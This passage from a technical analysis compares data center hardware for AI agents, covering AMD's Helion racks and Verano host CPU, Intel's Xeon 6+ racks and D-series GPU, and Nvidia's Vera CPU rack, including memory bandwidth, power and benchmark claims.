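The network becomes a serious constraint if the racks exchange the model's intermediate results instead of text. An operator might do this to free GPU memory, storing the results for idle conversations in the CPU rack's cheaper memory. In Llama 3.3 70B, a conversation of 119,000 tokens produces about 39 gigabytes of intermediate results at 16 bits, roughly 80,000 times the size of the text. Moving them takes 0.4 seconds over an 800-gigabit link with no other traffic, and moving them on 3% of the rack's calls would require about 100 terabits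 per second. Newer models often store much less per token, but still vastly more than the text itself.

Agents also need to load files and sandbox images, which can create far more traffic than their conversations. Most of this traffic would exist even without the separation. The operator still has to buy the switches and cables, and has one more system to configure and secure. For ordinary text-based agents, this added expense and work is unlikely to outweigh the value of using GPUs that would otherwise stand idle.

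AMD's announcement does not address the networking concern directly. In it, Dan McNamara, who leads AMD's computing and enterprise AI business, argued that agent work is too varied for one design because personal agents, business applications and code execution need different hardware. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, similarly predicted at the summit that data centers would need "a mix of CPUs, GPUs, purpose-built ASICs" (ASICs are chips designed for one purpose). AMD offers both arrangements, since customers that don't want to separate agents from models can buy the all-in-one rack. Offering both is a sensible way to sell hardware, but it does not show which arrangement costs less. Running the same agents in both and comparing the cost of each completed task would be a useful test.

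### Conflicting details

Helion's quoted network bandwidth is hard to interpret. Thomas reported up to 102 terabits per second and said AMD had not specified how it calculated the figure. ServerNews reported 102.4 terabits per second for the all-in-one rack.

The figure could come from 128 network cards at 800 gigabits per second, the speed AMD's Helios brochure lists for its Vulcano cards. That would be one card for each processor in the CPU-only rack, but an odd number for a rack with 16 GPUs. The figure also matches the capacity of a single top-end Ethernet switch chip, such as Broadcom's Tomahawk 6. If ServerNews assigned the figure to the right rack, the switch chip is the more likely explanation. The figure would then be the switch's maximum traffic, and the servers might be able to send much less.

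Reports also disagree about the rack standard. ServerNews and Killian said that Helion uses ORv3, while Tom's Hardware said ORv4. AMD's announcement, as Gibson published it, refers only to an OCP specification, without giving a version. ORv3 is better supported, because two outlets reported it independently and ServerNews also gave a height. All three described a 21-inch rack, but the version could matter to a customer who has to match power equipment. The specification should settle the question.

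On availability, Tom's Hardware said that the design would ship in 2027, but AMD's announcement said that partners were still developing configurations and planned to make them available in November 2026. AMD's own date is the better guide to its plan. The two may not be entirely incompatible, since some processors for Helion could arrive later than others. Amir (2026), in *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip*, reported in July that the full Venice range would not ship until 2027. (x86 is the instruction set that AMD and Intel processors share, and most existing server software runs on it.)

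### What has reached the market since October

The processors arrived on time, and AMD announced on 10 November that the SP7 versions of Venice, sold as the EPYC 9006 series, were generally available. All the leading server vendors were shipping systems, according to Gibson's *AMD showcases 6th Gen AMD EPYC processors* (2026). Cloud services were less advanced, with Microsoft's Azure HDv2 machines in preview and Oracle's E7 machines still to come, as EconoTimes' *AMD Makes Zen 6 EPYC Chips Available as Cloud Services Advance* (2026) reported.

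AMD had first presented the series in July. Rißka's *AMD Epyc 9006 „Venice“* described four families: SP7 with and without the extra cache, SP8, and a low-power version. The first chips went mainly to Helios racks, and AMD planned to sell SP7 and SP8 more widely from the fourth quarter. AMD's performance figures from that time should be read with some caution because its main comparison used an estimated score for the EPYC 9996 on SPECrate, a standard test of how much work a server can do at once.

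New customers may not be able to get the chips even after general availability. HardverFokusz reported in a 1 October headline that AMD had sold its 2027 stock of Zen 6 processors, the generation that includes Venice. If that is right, companies without an existing contract may have to wait, or buy complete servers from a manufacturer that has a contract. Large buyers with long-term agreements, for whom AMD designed the CPU-only rack, would get most of the supply.

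There is much less evidence for complete Helion racks. In October, Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Supermicro and Hon Hai (Foxconn) said they planned to support the design, according to *AMD, AI 에이전트용 서버 랙 공개…CPU·GPU 필요에 따라 조합* (박, 2026). Thomas also listed Cisco among the companies that had issued statements of support. Such a statement commits a company to very little, and may lead to a finished rack or only to servers that a customer could install in one.

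EconoTimes reported on 12 November that the Helion range included more than ten certified rack models, but it did not name a manufacturer or model, identify who had certified the racks, or give a price or delivery date. As of early December, there was no clear public evidence that a customer could order a complete Helion rack from any of the named partners. Ordinary servers with the same processors are easier to identify. StorageReview reported that Giga Computing, a Gigabyte subsidiary, had scheduled its SP7 models for November. A company that wants CPUs for agents can use servers like these without waiting for Helion, though it would have to plan the power, cooling and networking itself.

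It is also unclear whether OCP has received the Helion specification. In October AMD said only that it planned to contribute the specification. AMD can already describe the design as OCP-based because the cabinet follows an existing standard, but that does not make the Helion specification public. OCP has a 30-day opt-out period, so even a specification approved on the day of the announcement might not have been published until 11 November. Until AMD signs the license agreement, manufacturers outside its group of partners have no assurance through OCP that they can build from the Helion design without AMD enforcing its patents against them.

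## How do the three companies' CPU racks compare?

Intel and Nvidia also have designs for CPU racks that run agents, which compete with Helion's CPU-only rack. Intel's has the most cores, AMD's the most threads and Nvidia's the most memory bandwidth. None of these totals shows which rack could run the most agents, because the cores differ so much in speed.

| | Intel Xeon 6+ racks (largest) | AMD Helion, CPU-only | Nvidia Vera CPU rack |
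|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | Probably 160 | 128 | 256 |
| Cores | More than 46,000 | 32,768 | 22,528 |
| Threads | About 46,000 | 65,536 | 45,056 |
| Core type | Efficiency cores (x86) | Dense Zen 6 cores (x86) | Olympus cores (Arm) |
| Memory | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 200 terabytes recommended, 400 maximum |
| Rack power | 133.45 kW | About 120 kW with liquid cooling or 60 kW with air, according to EconoTimes | Not disclosed |
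| Cooling | Not disclosed | Liquid or air | Liquid only |
| Availability in early December 2026 | Processors launched; server makers showed racks in October | Processors on sale; no clear evidence of complete racks on sale | Processors in production; no shipping date for the full rack |

### Intel's Xeon 6+ racks

Martin reported that many of the Xeon racks from Asus, Gigabyte, Supermicro and other server makers use the ORv3 cabinet format. Intel says some configurations hold more than 46,000 cores and draw 133.45 kilowatts.

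Intel did not give the number of processors, but it is probably 160, the smallest number of 288-core chips that exceeds 46,000 cores. The rack would then have 46,080 cores and use about 2.9 watts per core. At their rated 450 watts, the processors would draw 72 kilowatts, or 54% of the rack's power. That would leave 384 watts per processor for memory, storage, networking, cooling equipment and power conversion losses.

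Intel had presented a smaller design in June. Futurum's *Intel’s COMPUTEX Keynote Reframes an Iconic Company as a Silicon-to-Systems AI Lab* described a liquid-cooled rack with 128 Xeon 6+ processors and 36,864 cores. It drew roughly 100 kilowatts and took up 32 standard rack units (about 1.4 meters) of height. The largest October racks have a quarter more cores and draw a third more power, so their higher density does not appear to come from better efficiency.

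The June design also supports the 120-kilowatt figure for Helion. It leaves about 330 watts per processor for the rest of the rack, almost the same as a full 120-kilowatt Helion rack would with 600-watt processors.

### Nvidia's Vera CPU rack

Nvidia's Vera processor has only 88 cores, but its rack holds up to 256 processors. According to Nvidia's specifications, that gives 22,528 cores and 45,056 threads in a 48-unit cabinet that uses only liquid cooling. The recommended 200 terabytes of memory provides almost 9 gigabytes per core, more than twice the highest peak of 4 gigabytes that Zheng and colleagues measured for a coding agent.

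Nvidia has not published its rack's total power. Customers can set each processor's limit between 250 and 450 watts, so the processors alone would draw between 64 and 115 kilowatts. At the highest setting, the rack would probably draw more than Intel's, because its other parts together are unlikely to use less than about 70 watts per processor.

Nvidia chose fewer, faster cores because an agent often can't call the model again until its current tool finishes. GamesBeat's *Nvidia Vera CPU Architecture* described the core as suited to delay-sensitive work that runs many tasks at once. According to Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet, each core completes up to 50% more instructions per clock cycle than one in Grace, the company's previous server CPU. All 88 cores sit on a single piece of silicon and share a cache, which avoids the extra delay of exchanging data between separate pieces.

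Nvidia's Vera CPU entered full production, with shipments due later in 2026, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia announces full production for Vera CPU shipping later this year*. Nvidia has since delivered the first systems to Anthropic, OpenAI, Oracle and SpaceX's AI division.

It is less clear whether customers can buy the complete 256-processor rack. GamesBeat's *Nvidia touts adoption for Vera CPU from world’s tech leaders* described Vera as available in dense racks, while Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera CPU moves into production for agentic AI workloads* used the future tense. Nvidia still labels the rack's specifications preliminary. Customers who don't need a full rack can choose air-cooled servers with two Vera processors.

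### Why core counts mislead

Xeon 6+ cores are efficiency cores, which are smaller and simpler than full-size cores and use less power. *Intel and pals cram 36,864 CPU cores into a 100kW rack* describes Intel's two rack designs from June, each with up to 128 processors and a 100-kilowatt power limit. One has 36,864 efficiency cores and the other has 16,384 full-size cores, so the first does more work only if an efficiency core does at least 44% as much as a full-size one. Intel offers both and intends the full-size cores for agents that need quick responses.

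AMD's cores are a compromise between these two types. Tom's Hardware described the 256-core processor in Helion as AMD's dense design. In earlier generations, AMD's dense cores could run the same programs as its standard cores but had lower top speeds and less cache.

The three processors differ in their specifications per core. Intel's *Computex 2026 Data Center Group Press Deck* (2026) lists memory running at 8,000 million transfers per second, which gives the Xeon's 12 memory channels a combined bandwidth of 768 gigabytes per second.

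| Per core | Xeon 6+ | EPYC 9996 | Vera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threads | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Rated processor power | 1.6 watts | 1.6 or 2.3 watts | 2.8 to 5.1 watts |
| Memory bandwidth | 2.7 GB/s | 6.4 GB/s | 13.6 GB/s |

Thread counts can also be misleading, because threads on AMD and Nvidia chips share a core, while each Intel core runs only one. Helion has 42% more threads than Intel's rack (65,536 against 46,080), but that does not give it 42% more capacity. Vera divides important parts of each core between its two threads, which makes their speed more predictable when the machine is busy.

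Clock speed, the number of cycles a core completes each second, also varies within a product line. The July launch coverage of AMD's new processors mentioned both 256 cores and speeds above 5 gigahertz, but one chip may not be able to run all 256 cores that fast. A processor usually slows down as more of its cores become busy, because they share limited power.

Memory bandwidth matters most for tools that read a lot of data. If every core in a processor read a separate gigabyte from memory at the same time, the reads would take about 0.07 seconds on Vera, 0.16 on the EPYC 9996 and 0.37 on the Xeon 6+. This difference would mostly disappear for a program that keeps its data in the processor's cache.

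Cabinet size explains less of the difference in core counts. Helion and the Vera rack both have about 2.1 meters of vertical space for equipment, and HPE's rack of 81,920 Venice cores packs AMD's processors much more densely than Helion does. Power limits the racks more than space does. Arm, which designs the instruction set that Vera uses, plans a rack with 45,696 cores, almost as many as Intel's largest rack, but it would draw 200 kilowatts, 50% more than Intel's.

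With faster cores, an operator needs fewer of them to support each GPU. In the earlier sizing example, with 2 seconds of model time and 3 seconds of tool time per cycle, a full Vera rack could support about 235 GPUs at 96 busy cores per GPU. If a Xeon core took twice as long to run the same tools, each GPU would need 192 cores, and Intel's rack could support 240 GPUs.

Intel's rack, with more but slower cores, would therefore keep about as many GPUs busy as Nvidia's. But each cycle would take 8 seconds on Intel's rack and 5 on Nvidia's, so a user would wait 80 seconds instead of 50 for a task with ten cycles. With Intel's rack, the GPU's operator would also have to store intermediate results for 256 agents at a time instead of 160.

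### What the companies' benchmarks show

Nvidia claims that Vera compiles programs, analyzes code and runs Python 1.7 to 1.9 times as fast as an x86 processor. These are useful tests because coding agents do all three. However, Nvidia does not name the x86 processor or give its number of cores, and does not make clear whether it compared single cores or whole processors.

If Nvidia compared single cores, a Vera rack could do the work of about 38,000 to 43,000 of the x86 cores. If it compared whole processors and the rival had 128 cores, the rack could do the work of 56,000 to 62,000. The datasheet came out a month before AMD launched Venice, so Nvidia probably compared Vera with an older chip.

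The results from AMD's launch were nearly the opposite. Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD EPYC Venice CPUs Stomp NVIDIA's Vera*, reported that Venice was 20% faster than Vera on a single core and had 2.2 times the throughput, or total work per second. If the throughput figure compares a 256-core Venice with an 88-core Vera, Venice has 2.9 times as many cores, so each would do about three-quarters as much work as a Vera core when all of them are busy. The 20% advantage may come from a faster Venice model with fewer cores, or from a test in which one core could use most of the processor's power.

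By the same figure, Helion would do only about 10% more work than Nvidia's rack, because Nvidia's has twice as many processors. At their highest power ratings, Helion's processors would use 77 kilowatts in total, compared with 115 for Nvidia's. If AMD's figure is accurate, efficiency is a better argument for Helion than total work per rack.

Intel's claims are harder to compare with the others. Intel says the Xeon 6+ delivers up to 2.5 times the performance of the previous generation, and up to 45% better "performance per thread per watt" than the competition. The second measure favors processors with one thread per core. If two processors did the same total work with the same power and number of cores, but one ran two threads on each core, that one would score half as well.

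Intel has also published results for features that could help with agents. In tests with the software company SAP, a system that combined ordinary memory with memory attached through an expansion link kept 96% of the performance of ordinary memory alone, at about 25% lower cost. A built-in compression engine made snapshots, which save a program's state, about 1.2 times as fast, and operators could use snapshots to pause idle agents and free memory. Neither result measures how many agents a rack can run.

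All these figures come from companies that sell the processors, and customers' statements are weaker evidence. Lynn Martin, president of NYSE Group, said the stock exchange would work with HPE and the data-streaming company Redpanda to use Vera to increase capacity and reduce delays. The exchange processes more than 1.1 trillion messages a day, so this use would be demanding, but moving market data is very different from running agents.

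### Counting agents instead of cores

Intel wants the industry to judge racks by the number of agents they can support. Eibschitz Segal, in *Count the Work Done. Not Just the Cores*, proposed a measure called "delivered agents per rack". It is the number of agent workflows that a rack can reliably complete at the required speed and quality, within set limits on power and cost. The article, which Intel published, expresses it as a product:

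Delivered agents = theoretical agents × routing efficiency × resource balance × offload efficiency

The theoretical number of agents a rack can support depends on its processors, memory and bandwidth. This number is multiplied by three factors. Routing efficiency measures how well the system assigns work, and resource balance accounts for bottlenecks and queues. Offload efficiency reflects the capacity an operator recovers by moving routine jobs, such as compression, from ordinary cores to specialized circuits. If a rack could support 10,000 agents in theory and the three factors were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, it would support 6,840 in practice.

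The formula may help engineers find out what uses up capacity, but buyers don't need it. They can add agents until responses become too slow and count how many are running. The theoretical number is also hard to define. Nvidia advertises more than 22,500 "concurrent CPU environments" per rack, which is one per core. With the recommended memory, the same rack could hold 50,000 agents if each reserved 4 gigabytes. Its processors could handle more than 170,000 if each agent used 13% of a core, the average that Zheng and colleagues measured with their first model.

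Intel plans to report results at a p99 latency target, a time limit that 99% of responses must meet. If the target applies to individual tool calls rather than whole requests, a rack could meet it and still often delay users' requests. The developers' requests that Zhu and colleagues analyzed involved an average of 10.8 tool calls. If each call independently had a 1% chance of missing its limit, about one request in ten would include at least one slow call.

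To support the new measure, Eibschitz Segal cited an analysis of 739 conversations with Claude Code. Processing and waiting on the CPU took less than 1% of total time when the system handled one request, but up to 15% when it handled 32 at once. Most of the increase came from scheduling and queues. This is good evidence that a test with one agent can miss problems that appear under load. But even with no CPU time, those 32 requests would finish at most 15% sooner.

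A faster core can shorten a queue considerably, although Eibschitz Segal also argued that it "cannot make a queue disappear". Suppose jobs arrive at random, take one second on average and keep a single core busy 80% of the time. In a standard queueing model, the average job takes 5 seconds, 4 of them spent waiting. Adding a second core reduces the total to about 1.2 seconds, while replacing the first with one twice as fast reduces it to about 0.8. Intel's argument is stronger when jobs are waiting for a disk, a database or a badly designed scheduler.

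AMD has made a similar move toward counting agents. *AMD splits Zen 7 into three EPYC families for 2028* (James, 2026) reported in July that the company had started selling server CPUs "by the agent". A shared unit would help buyers only if the companies also agreed on what an agent does and how quickly it must respond. Eibschitz Segal said every performance claim, including Intel's, should state the number of simultaneous agents, the latency target and the losses between theoretical and delivered capacity. Intel endorsed the measure in its October announcement but gave only core counts and power for the new racks.

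### What a fair test would have to fix

A fair test would give every rack the same agent tasks. Testers could record real sessions and play back the model's replies at a fixed speed, so that differences between models or GPUs would not affect the result. They would also need to use the same kind of sandbox on every rack and compile the software properly for both x86 and Arm. Only tasks finished correctly and on time should count, because a rack could run many agents that fail.

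A fair comparison would also give each rack the same power budget. At the quoted rack power, 100 kilowatts would supply about 34,500 of Intel's cores or 27,300 of AMD's, a smaller gap than between the full racks. Testers would have to measure Nvidia's rack to include it. They should run the workload on each company's full rack, because multiplying the result from one server would miss delays in shared networks and storage.

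Comparing the racks would require more than one test task. Compiling code benefits from fast cores, while searching a large document collection benefits from memory bandwidth. Web search agents spend much of their time waiting for other companies' servers, so the best rack for them may be the one that holds the most agents in memory at the lowest cost.

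## What is AMD's new kind of EPYC processor?

AMD is developing an EPYC server CPU, code-named Verano, to supply data and work to the GPUs that will follow those in its Helios rack. *AMD 차세대 서버 CPU에 LPDDR5X…저전력 D램 수요 확대* (박, 2026) reported that Lisa Su showed the chip in public for the first time in the summit's opening keynote on 12 October. It is the first EPYC processor with an interface for LPDDR memory. AMD will sell it as the EPYC 9006 LP and plans to release it in the second half of 2027.

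### What a host processor does

A CPU that manages GPUs is called their host. When a request arrives, the host converts the text into tokens and groups requests for the GPUs to process together. It copies any missing data into GPU memory and issues the instructions that start the arithmetic. When the GPUs finish, it converts the output tokens back into text. If the host falls behind, the GPUs wait. In today's Helios rack, 18 Venice processors host 72 GPUs, four each.

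AMD has linked Verano to its Instinct MI500 GPUs since 2025. That year, TechRadar's *Here is a glimpse of the absurdly powerful AI rack* described a planned rack with 144 of these GPUs. xpu.pub's *AMD Scales Epyc 9006 “Venice” to 256 Cores* called the new rack Helios 500.

The two chips will communicate over xGMI, AMD's own link, at up to 112 gigabits per second per lane, according to *AMD EPYC Verano "Highest Frequency" & Venice-X "3D V-Cache" CPUs Launch* (Mujtaba, 2026). PCIe 6.0, the standard connection, carries 64 gigabits per second per lane. AMD has not published the number of lanes per GPU, but PCIe links commonly use 16. An xGMI link with 16 lanes would carry about 224 gigabytes per second in each direction.

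A fast link makes the host's memory more useful as overflow for the GPUs. In the earlier example, a conversation of 119,000 tokens with Llama 3.3 70B produced 39 gigabytes of intermediate results. Verano's 1.5 terabytes could hold the results of nearly 40 such conversations while their agents ran tools. A GPU could retrieve one conversation's results in about 0.17 seconds over the 16-lane link, compared with 0.4 seconds from another rack over an 800-gigabit network.

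### How LPDDR5X differs from other memory

Most servers use DDR5 memory on RDIMMs, long circuit boards that stand upright in slots. MRDIMMs are a faster version. LPDDR5X chips run at a lower voltage, and phone and laptop makers usually solder them to the main board. SOCAMM2 is a standard for putting these chips on a small, replaceable module that lies flat.

| | DDR5 (Venice, largest socket) | LPDDR5X on SOCAMM2 (Verano) | HBM (MI455X GPU in Helios) |
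|---|---|---|---|
| Peak bandwidth per processor | 1.0 TB/s with RDIMMs, 1.6 with MRDIMMs | 0.8 TB/s | About 19 to 24 TB/s |
| Capacity per processor | 4 TB with sixteen 256 GB modules | Up to 1.5 TB | About 430 GB |
| Repair | Replace the module | Replace the module | Replace the whole GPU package |

The HBM bandwidth is a range because published totals for the 72 GPUs in a Helios rack differ. NAND Research gave 1.4 petabytes per second, while slides from AMD (2026) gave 1.7.

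AMD says LPDDR5X uses 30% to 40% less power than DDR5 modules of similar bandwidth, according to ServerNews' *Процессоры EPYC Verano 9006 LP для суперчипов AMD выйдут в следующем году* (2026). The saving is small compared with the power GPUs use. If DDR5 for one host drew 150 watts, LPDDR5X would save 45 to 60 watts, or about 1 kilowatt across 18 hosts, which is less than 1% of a 150-kilowatt rack's power.

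The shape of the modules may matter as much as the power they save. SOCAMM2 modules take up less space than RDIMMs, and because they lie flat, designers can use simpler cold plates, the metal blocks that carry heat into the cooling liquid. AMD's *A Look Ahead* (2026) listed both advantages. Both are useful in a GPU tray, where the host's memory shares limited space with GPUs, network cards and coolant pipes.

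The main weakness of LPDDR5X is error handling. DDR5 chips correct small errors internally, and server modules add a second layer of protection that can handle the failure of several bits or a link. Some modules also carry spare memory, so a server can keep running when a component fails. LPDDR5X lacks much of this protection because it was designed for phones, which don't have to run without interruption for years.

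Memory makers are adding extra chips, software and controller features to close the gap. Even so, AMD wrote in April that LPDDR5X might at first suit only selected uses, mainly those where software can recover from hardware failures.

AI software can often recover from a failure, because training programs save their progress regularly and an inference service can send a failed request to another server. But a memory failure that crashes a host also stops its GPUs, and in a large training run, one such crash can force thousands of other GPUs to go back to the last saved point. Buyers should therefore ask for measured failure rates as well as power figures.

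### How much bandwidth Verano has

AMD's November slides list 24 memory channels at up to 8,533 million transfers per second, and a total bandwidth of up to 0.8 terabytes per second, according to TecStudio's *AMD EPYC Verano terá até 192 núcleos e memória LPDDR5X* (2026). The width of a channel follows from these numbers. If each channel carries 32 bits, or 4 bytes, per transfer, the total is:

24 channels × 4 bytes × 8,533 million transfers per second = 819 gigabytes per second

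If the channels were 64 bits wide, as in ordinary DDR5 modules, the total would be twice AMD's figure. Comparing channel counts alone is misleading because Verano's 24 channels have a smaller combined width than Venice's 16.

| | Total width | Transfers per second | Peak bandwidth | Per core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verano, 72 cores | 768 bits | 8,533 million | 819 GB/s | 11.4 GB/s |
| Verano, 192 cores | 768 bits | 8,533 million | 819 GB/s | 4.3 GB/s |
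| Venice, 256 cores | 1,024 bits | 12,800 million | 1,638 GB/s | 6.4 GB/s |
| Nvidia Vera, 88 cores | Probably 1,024 bits | 9,600 million | About 1,200 GB/s | 13.6 GB/s |

AMD's choice of memory for Verano makes sense for its power and size, but Verano has half the peak memory bandwidth of Venice and about two-thirds that of Vera, which also uses LPDDR5X on SOCAMM2 modules. Venice would still reach 1,024 gigabytes per second with ordinary RDIMMs.

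The shortfall could affect GPUs that use host memory heavily. Four 16-lane links running at full xGMI speed could together carry 896 gigabytes per second, slightly more than Verano's memory can supply. But the four GPUs would rarely all use their links at full speed at once, and they read a model's parameters from their own HBM.

The memory capacity also follows from the modules. A SOCAMM2 module is 128 bits wide, so 768 bits require six of them. Micron has shipped samples or early modules of 256 gigabytes to its partners, and six of those provide 1.5 terabytes. That is slightly less than the 1.7 terabytes of HBM on four of today's MI455X GPUs, so a host with four of them could not hold a full copy of the GPUs' memory in its own memory.

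### Is it 72 cores or 192?

Reports from the summer and early October listed Verano with 72 cores. Mujtaba took that number from slides AMD showed in July, and Shilov (2026), in *AMD's EPYC Verano AI host CPU will reportedly use a special SB1*, repeated it four days before the keynote. After Su showed the chip, Giannotti (2026), in *Novas CPUs AMD EPYC Verano apostam em LPDDR5X e até 192 núcleos*, reported up to 192 cores. 박 noticed the conflict and said the final configuration needed confirmation.

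According to AMD's November statements, which include both versions, the processor has up to six active compute chiplets, small pieces of silicon that AMD combines in one package. Two more positions hold inactive pieces.

| | High-speed version | Dense version |
|---|---|---|
| Core type | Zen 6 | Zen 6c |
| Cores per chiplet | 12 | 32 |
| Maximum cores | 72 | 192 |
| Maximum threads | 144 | 384 |
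| Top clock speed | 5.3 GHz | 4.1 GHz |

The rest of the package has the same type of design in both versions. Two more chiplets handle input and output, and each connects to two six-channel memory controllers, for a total of 24 channels. Both versions have 4 megabytes of cache per core.

AMD hasn't said which version it will pair with the MI500. The 72-core one seems better for a pure host, since GPUs sometimes wait for a single thread to prepare their next instructions, and in July AMD emphasized the chip's speeds of up to 5 GHz.

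The dense version would leave more cores for running tools beside the GPUs. If each processor hosted four GPUs, the dense version would have 48 cores per GPU and the high-speed version 18. In the earlier sizing example, each second of tool time required 32 cores per GPU. The dense version could therefore support tool steps of about 1.5 seconds, and the high-speed version about 0.6 seconds, if the host's own work took no cores.

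### Which socket does it use?

The reports also differed on the socket, the part of the motherboard that holds the processor. Wccftech's *AMD Goes Bigger With EPYC Venice and Verano* described the SP8 socket as a design for Verano, and in July Mujtaba still said the chip would use SP8. That same month, xpu.pub said the LP models would use a different package from SP7 and SP8.

The name SB1 appeared in early October. HardverFokusz.hu's *AMD Verano* (2026) traced it to a product called SB1-4U-ACTIVE, listed by the cooler manufacturer Dynatron. AMD's November slides confirm the SB1 platform and list its power for computing as up to 500 watts.

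The technical details also suggest that Verano does not use SP8. Venice processors for SP8 have eight DDR5 channels, or 512 bits of data, while Verano needs 768 bits for LPDDR5X. Customers will not be able to replace a Venice in an existing server with a Verano. Dynatron's product name suggests a cooler with a fan for a 4U server, so some manufacturers may plan air-cooled Verano servers as well as liquid-cooled racks.

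### How Verano and Venice divide the work

AMD (2026) divides data center CPU work into three jobs: running agents, hosting GPUs, and running databases and other business software. Venice currently covers all three. Its densest models run agents, its faster models host GPUs, and AMD intends the smaller SP8 models mainly for business software. Verano will take over hosting in AMD's next GPU racks, while Venice continues with the other two jobs.

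In a data center with both Venice and Verano processors, a coding agent's harness and tools might run on Venice in a Helion rack. Each time the agent called the model, the request would go over the network to a Verano processor in a GPU rack. Verano would prepare the request and pass it to the MI500 GPUs, then return the model's next command to Venice, which would run it.

This division is not strict. TecStudio and ServerNews both reported that AMD's slides list Helion among the AI host systems that Verano will support. Helion's all-in-one version contains GPUs, which need host CPUs, so a future configuration could include Verano. The CPU-only version will probably keep Venice, which has more cores and supports more memory.

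Nvidia uses the same processor, Vera, beside its Rubin GPUs and in its CPU-only rack for agents. A single processor is simpler to buy and maintain, and an operator can move software between the two kinds of rack without testing it on a different chip. AMD's customers will have to manage two sockets and two types of memory, although the same x86 programs will run on both processors.

In return, AMD can give agents more cores and more mature error handling. The error handling may matter less for agents than for databases. The developers' requests that Zhu and colleagues analyzed lasted 4.3 minutes on average, so an agent that had to restart after a memory error would usually lose only a few minutes of work, while a database failure can stop every application that depends on it. AMD expects DDR modules to remain the standard for general-purpose servers for years.

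Nvidia also has a head start because it has already delivered Vera systems to customers. By the time AMD plans to ship Verano, Nvidia will have had about a year of experience using LPDDR5X in those systems.

### Phone memory in servers

Server makers that use LPDDR5X compete with phone and laptop makers for the same kind of chip. Verano supports up to 1.5 terabytes of it, as much memory as in 128 phones with 12 gigabytes each. If AMD built its 144-GPU rack with one host processor for every four GPUs, the 36 processors could use as much memory as about 4,600 of those phones.

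CPU-only racks need far more memory. Nvidia recommends 200 terabytes for its Vera rack, about as much as nearly 17,000 phones use. A thousand of these racks would use as much as 17 million phones, or a little over 1% of the roughly 1.2 billion that manufacturers ship in a year. That alone would not cause a shortage, but it would add noticeably to demand when supply is already tight. Intel's D-series GPU also uses LPDDR5X, and Mujtaba reported that Tesla had chosen LPDDR for its A15 AI chip.

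A server that uses LPDDR5X instead of DDR5 still adds to the demand for memory. Samsung, SK hynix and Micron make both types, along with HBM, and a factory that produces more of one has less capacity for the others. AMD won't sell Verano until late 2027, so it cannot have contributed much to the shortages of 2026, but memory makers may have to plan production for it well before it goes on sale.

The SOCAMM2 standard should make supply somewhat more flexible. Nvidia's earlier modules used a proprietary design, but all three memory makers have announced or demonstrated SOCAMM2 products, so a server maker can look for another supplier if one runs short. Makers of cheap phones will find it harder to compete for scarce chips, because memory is a large part of a cheap phone's cost, while the buyer of a GPU rack can pay much more for host memory with little effect on the total price.

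## What can Intel's D-series GPU do?

Intel's D-series is a line of data center GPUs for inference. The first card, the D270, can hold much larger AI models than other cards of similar power, but it runs very large models slowly because its memory is slow compared with the HBM on the most expensive accelerators.

Intel announced the chip at the 2025 summit under the code name Crescent Island. At the 2026 summit it gave the chip its current name and published its speed.

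| | D-series GPU |
|---|---|
| Memory | 160 GB of LPDDR5X on Intel's own card, up to 480 GB on other manufacturers' cards |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.5 TB/s |
| Peak speed in FP8 | 1.3 petaflops |
| Power | 350 watts |
| Format | Air-cooled PCIe card, two slots wide |
| Cards per server | Up to eight |

Two Intel engineers, Mohan and Jiang (2026), explained in August in *Crescent Island* that Intel's own card will have 160 gigabytes of memory. Other manufacturers can build versions with up to 480 gigabytes, the figure in most headlines.

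The cards with more memory will probably have no more memory bandwidth, because denser memory chips would add capacity without widening the connection to the GPU. *Intel GPU D-Series Turns Crescent Island Into A 1.3 PFLOPS AI Beast* (Killian, 2026) reports that this connection is 1,280 bits wide, so it carries 160 bytes per transfer. At 9,600 million transfers per second, the speed of the LPDDR5X memory used with Nvidia's Vera, the bandwidth is 1,536 gigabytes per second, which matches Intel's figure.

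Mohan and Jiang's slides list remedies for LPDDR5X's weak error handling, including error-correcting codes, a background scan for errors and a way to retire faulty areas of memory. Intel says the error correction doesn't reduce capacity or bandwidth, but the slides give no failure rates.

ServerNews' *Анонсирован Intel GPU D270, оптимизированный для инференса агентного ИИ* (2026) reported that Intel was shipping engineering samples to server makers, cloud providers and software developers in October. That met the schedule Intel had set a year earlier, according to CRN's *Intel Reveals 160-GB, Energy-Efficient Inference GPU As Part Of New Yearly Cadence*. In November, Intel showed benchmark results and described liquid-cooled and dual-GPU versions. As of early December, there was no sign of a public price or an official launch date. TweakTown expects a full launch in 2027 at a lower price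 than Nvidia's and AMD's accelerators, but gives no figure.

### Why memory speed limits text generation

A GPU answers a request by first processing the whole prompt (prefill) and then generating the answer one token at a time (decoding). During prefill, it can apply each parameter it reads to thousands of tokens, so arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. When decoding for a single user, it applies each parameter to only one token per read.

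Intel says one card can support a model with up to 300 billion parameters. If the model is dense, meaning that it uses every parameter for every token, each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition. That makes 600 billion operations per token, which the D270 could perform in about half a millisecond at its peak speed. But at 8 bits each the parameters fill 300 gigabytes, and reading them takes 200 milliseconds. The arithmetic units would sit idle more than 99% of the time, and memory would set the limit:

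1,500 GB/s ÷ 300 GB = 5 tokens per second

Intel's claim is correct about capacity. A 480-gigabyte card would have 180 gigabytes left after loading the model, for the intermediate results of users' conversations. Intel's own card would fit the model only at 4 bits per parameter, which takes 150 gigabytes and leaves 10.

Five tokens per second is too slow for most agents. At that speed, the median model call in the developers' sessions, which was 214 tokens long, would take 43 seconds.

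Many large open models are now sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. If a 300-billion-parameter model used 30 billion per token, the GPU would have to read only 30 gigabytes each time. It could then generate up to 50 tokens per second for one user, and the same call would take about 4 seconds.

Intel designed the card around this change. Mohan and Jiang compared Llama 2 70B, a dense model from 2023, with Kimi K2, a sparse model with a trillion parameters. Kimi K2 takes up 7.5 times as much memory, but the GPU reads 4.4 times less data for each token. About half of that 4.4 factor comes from storing Kimi K2's parameters at 8 bits instead of 16. A card with plenty of fairly slow memory therefore suits a model like Kimi K2 better than it suits Llama 2.

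### How much do more users help?

Serving many users with each read raises the total output. The table shows the estimated effect on a 480-gigabyte card for two models with 300 billion parameters at 8 bits. The estimates assume that each conversation has 2 gigabytes of intermediate results, which the GPU also has to read for every token, and that each token in the sparse model uses a random tenth of the parameters.

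| Users at once | Dense model: tokens/s per user | Dense model: total tokens/s | Sparse model: tokens/s per user | Sparse model: total tokens/s |
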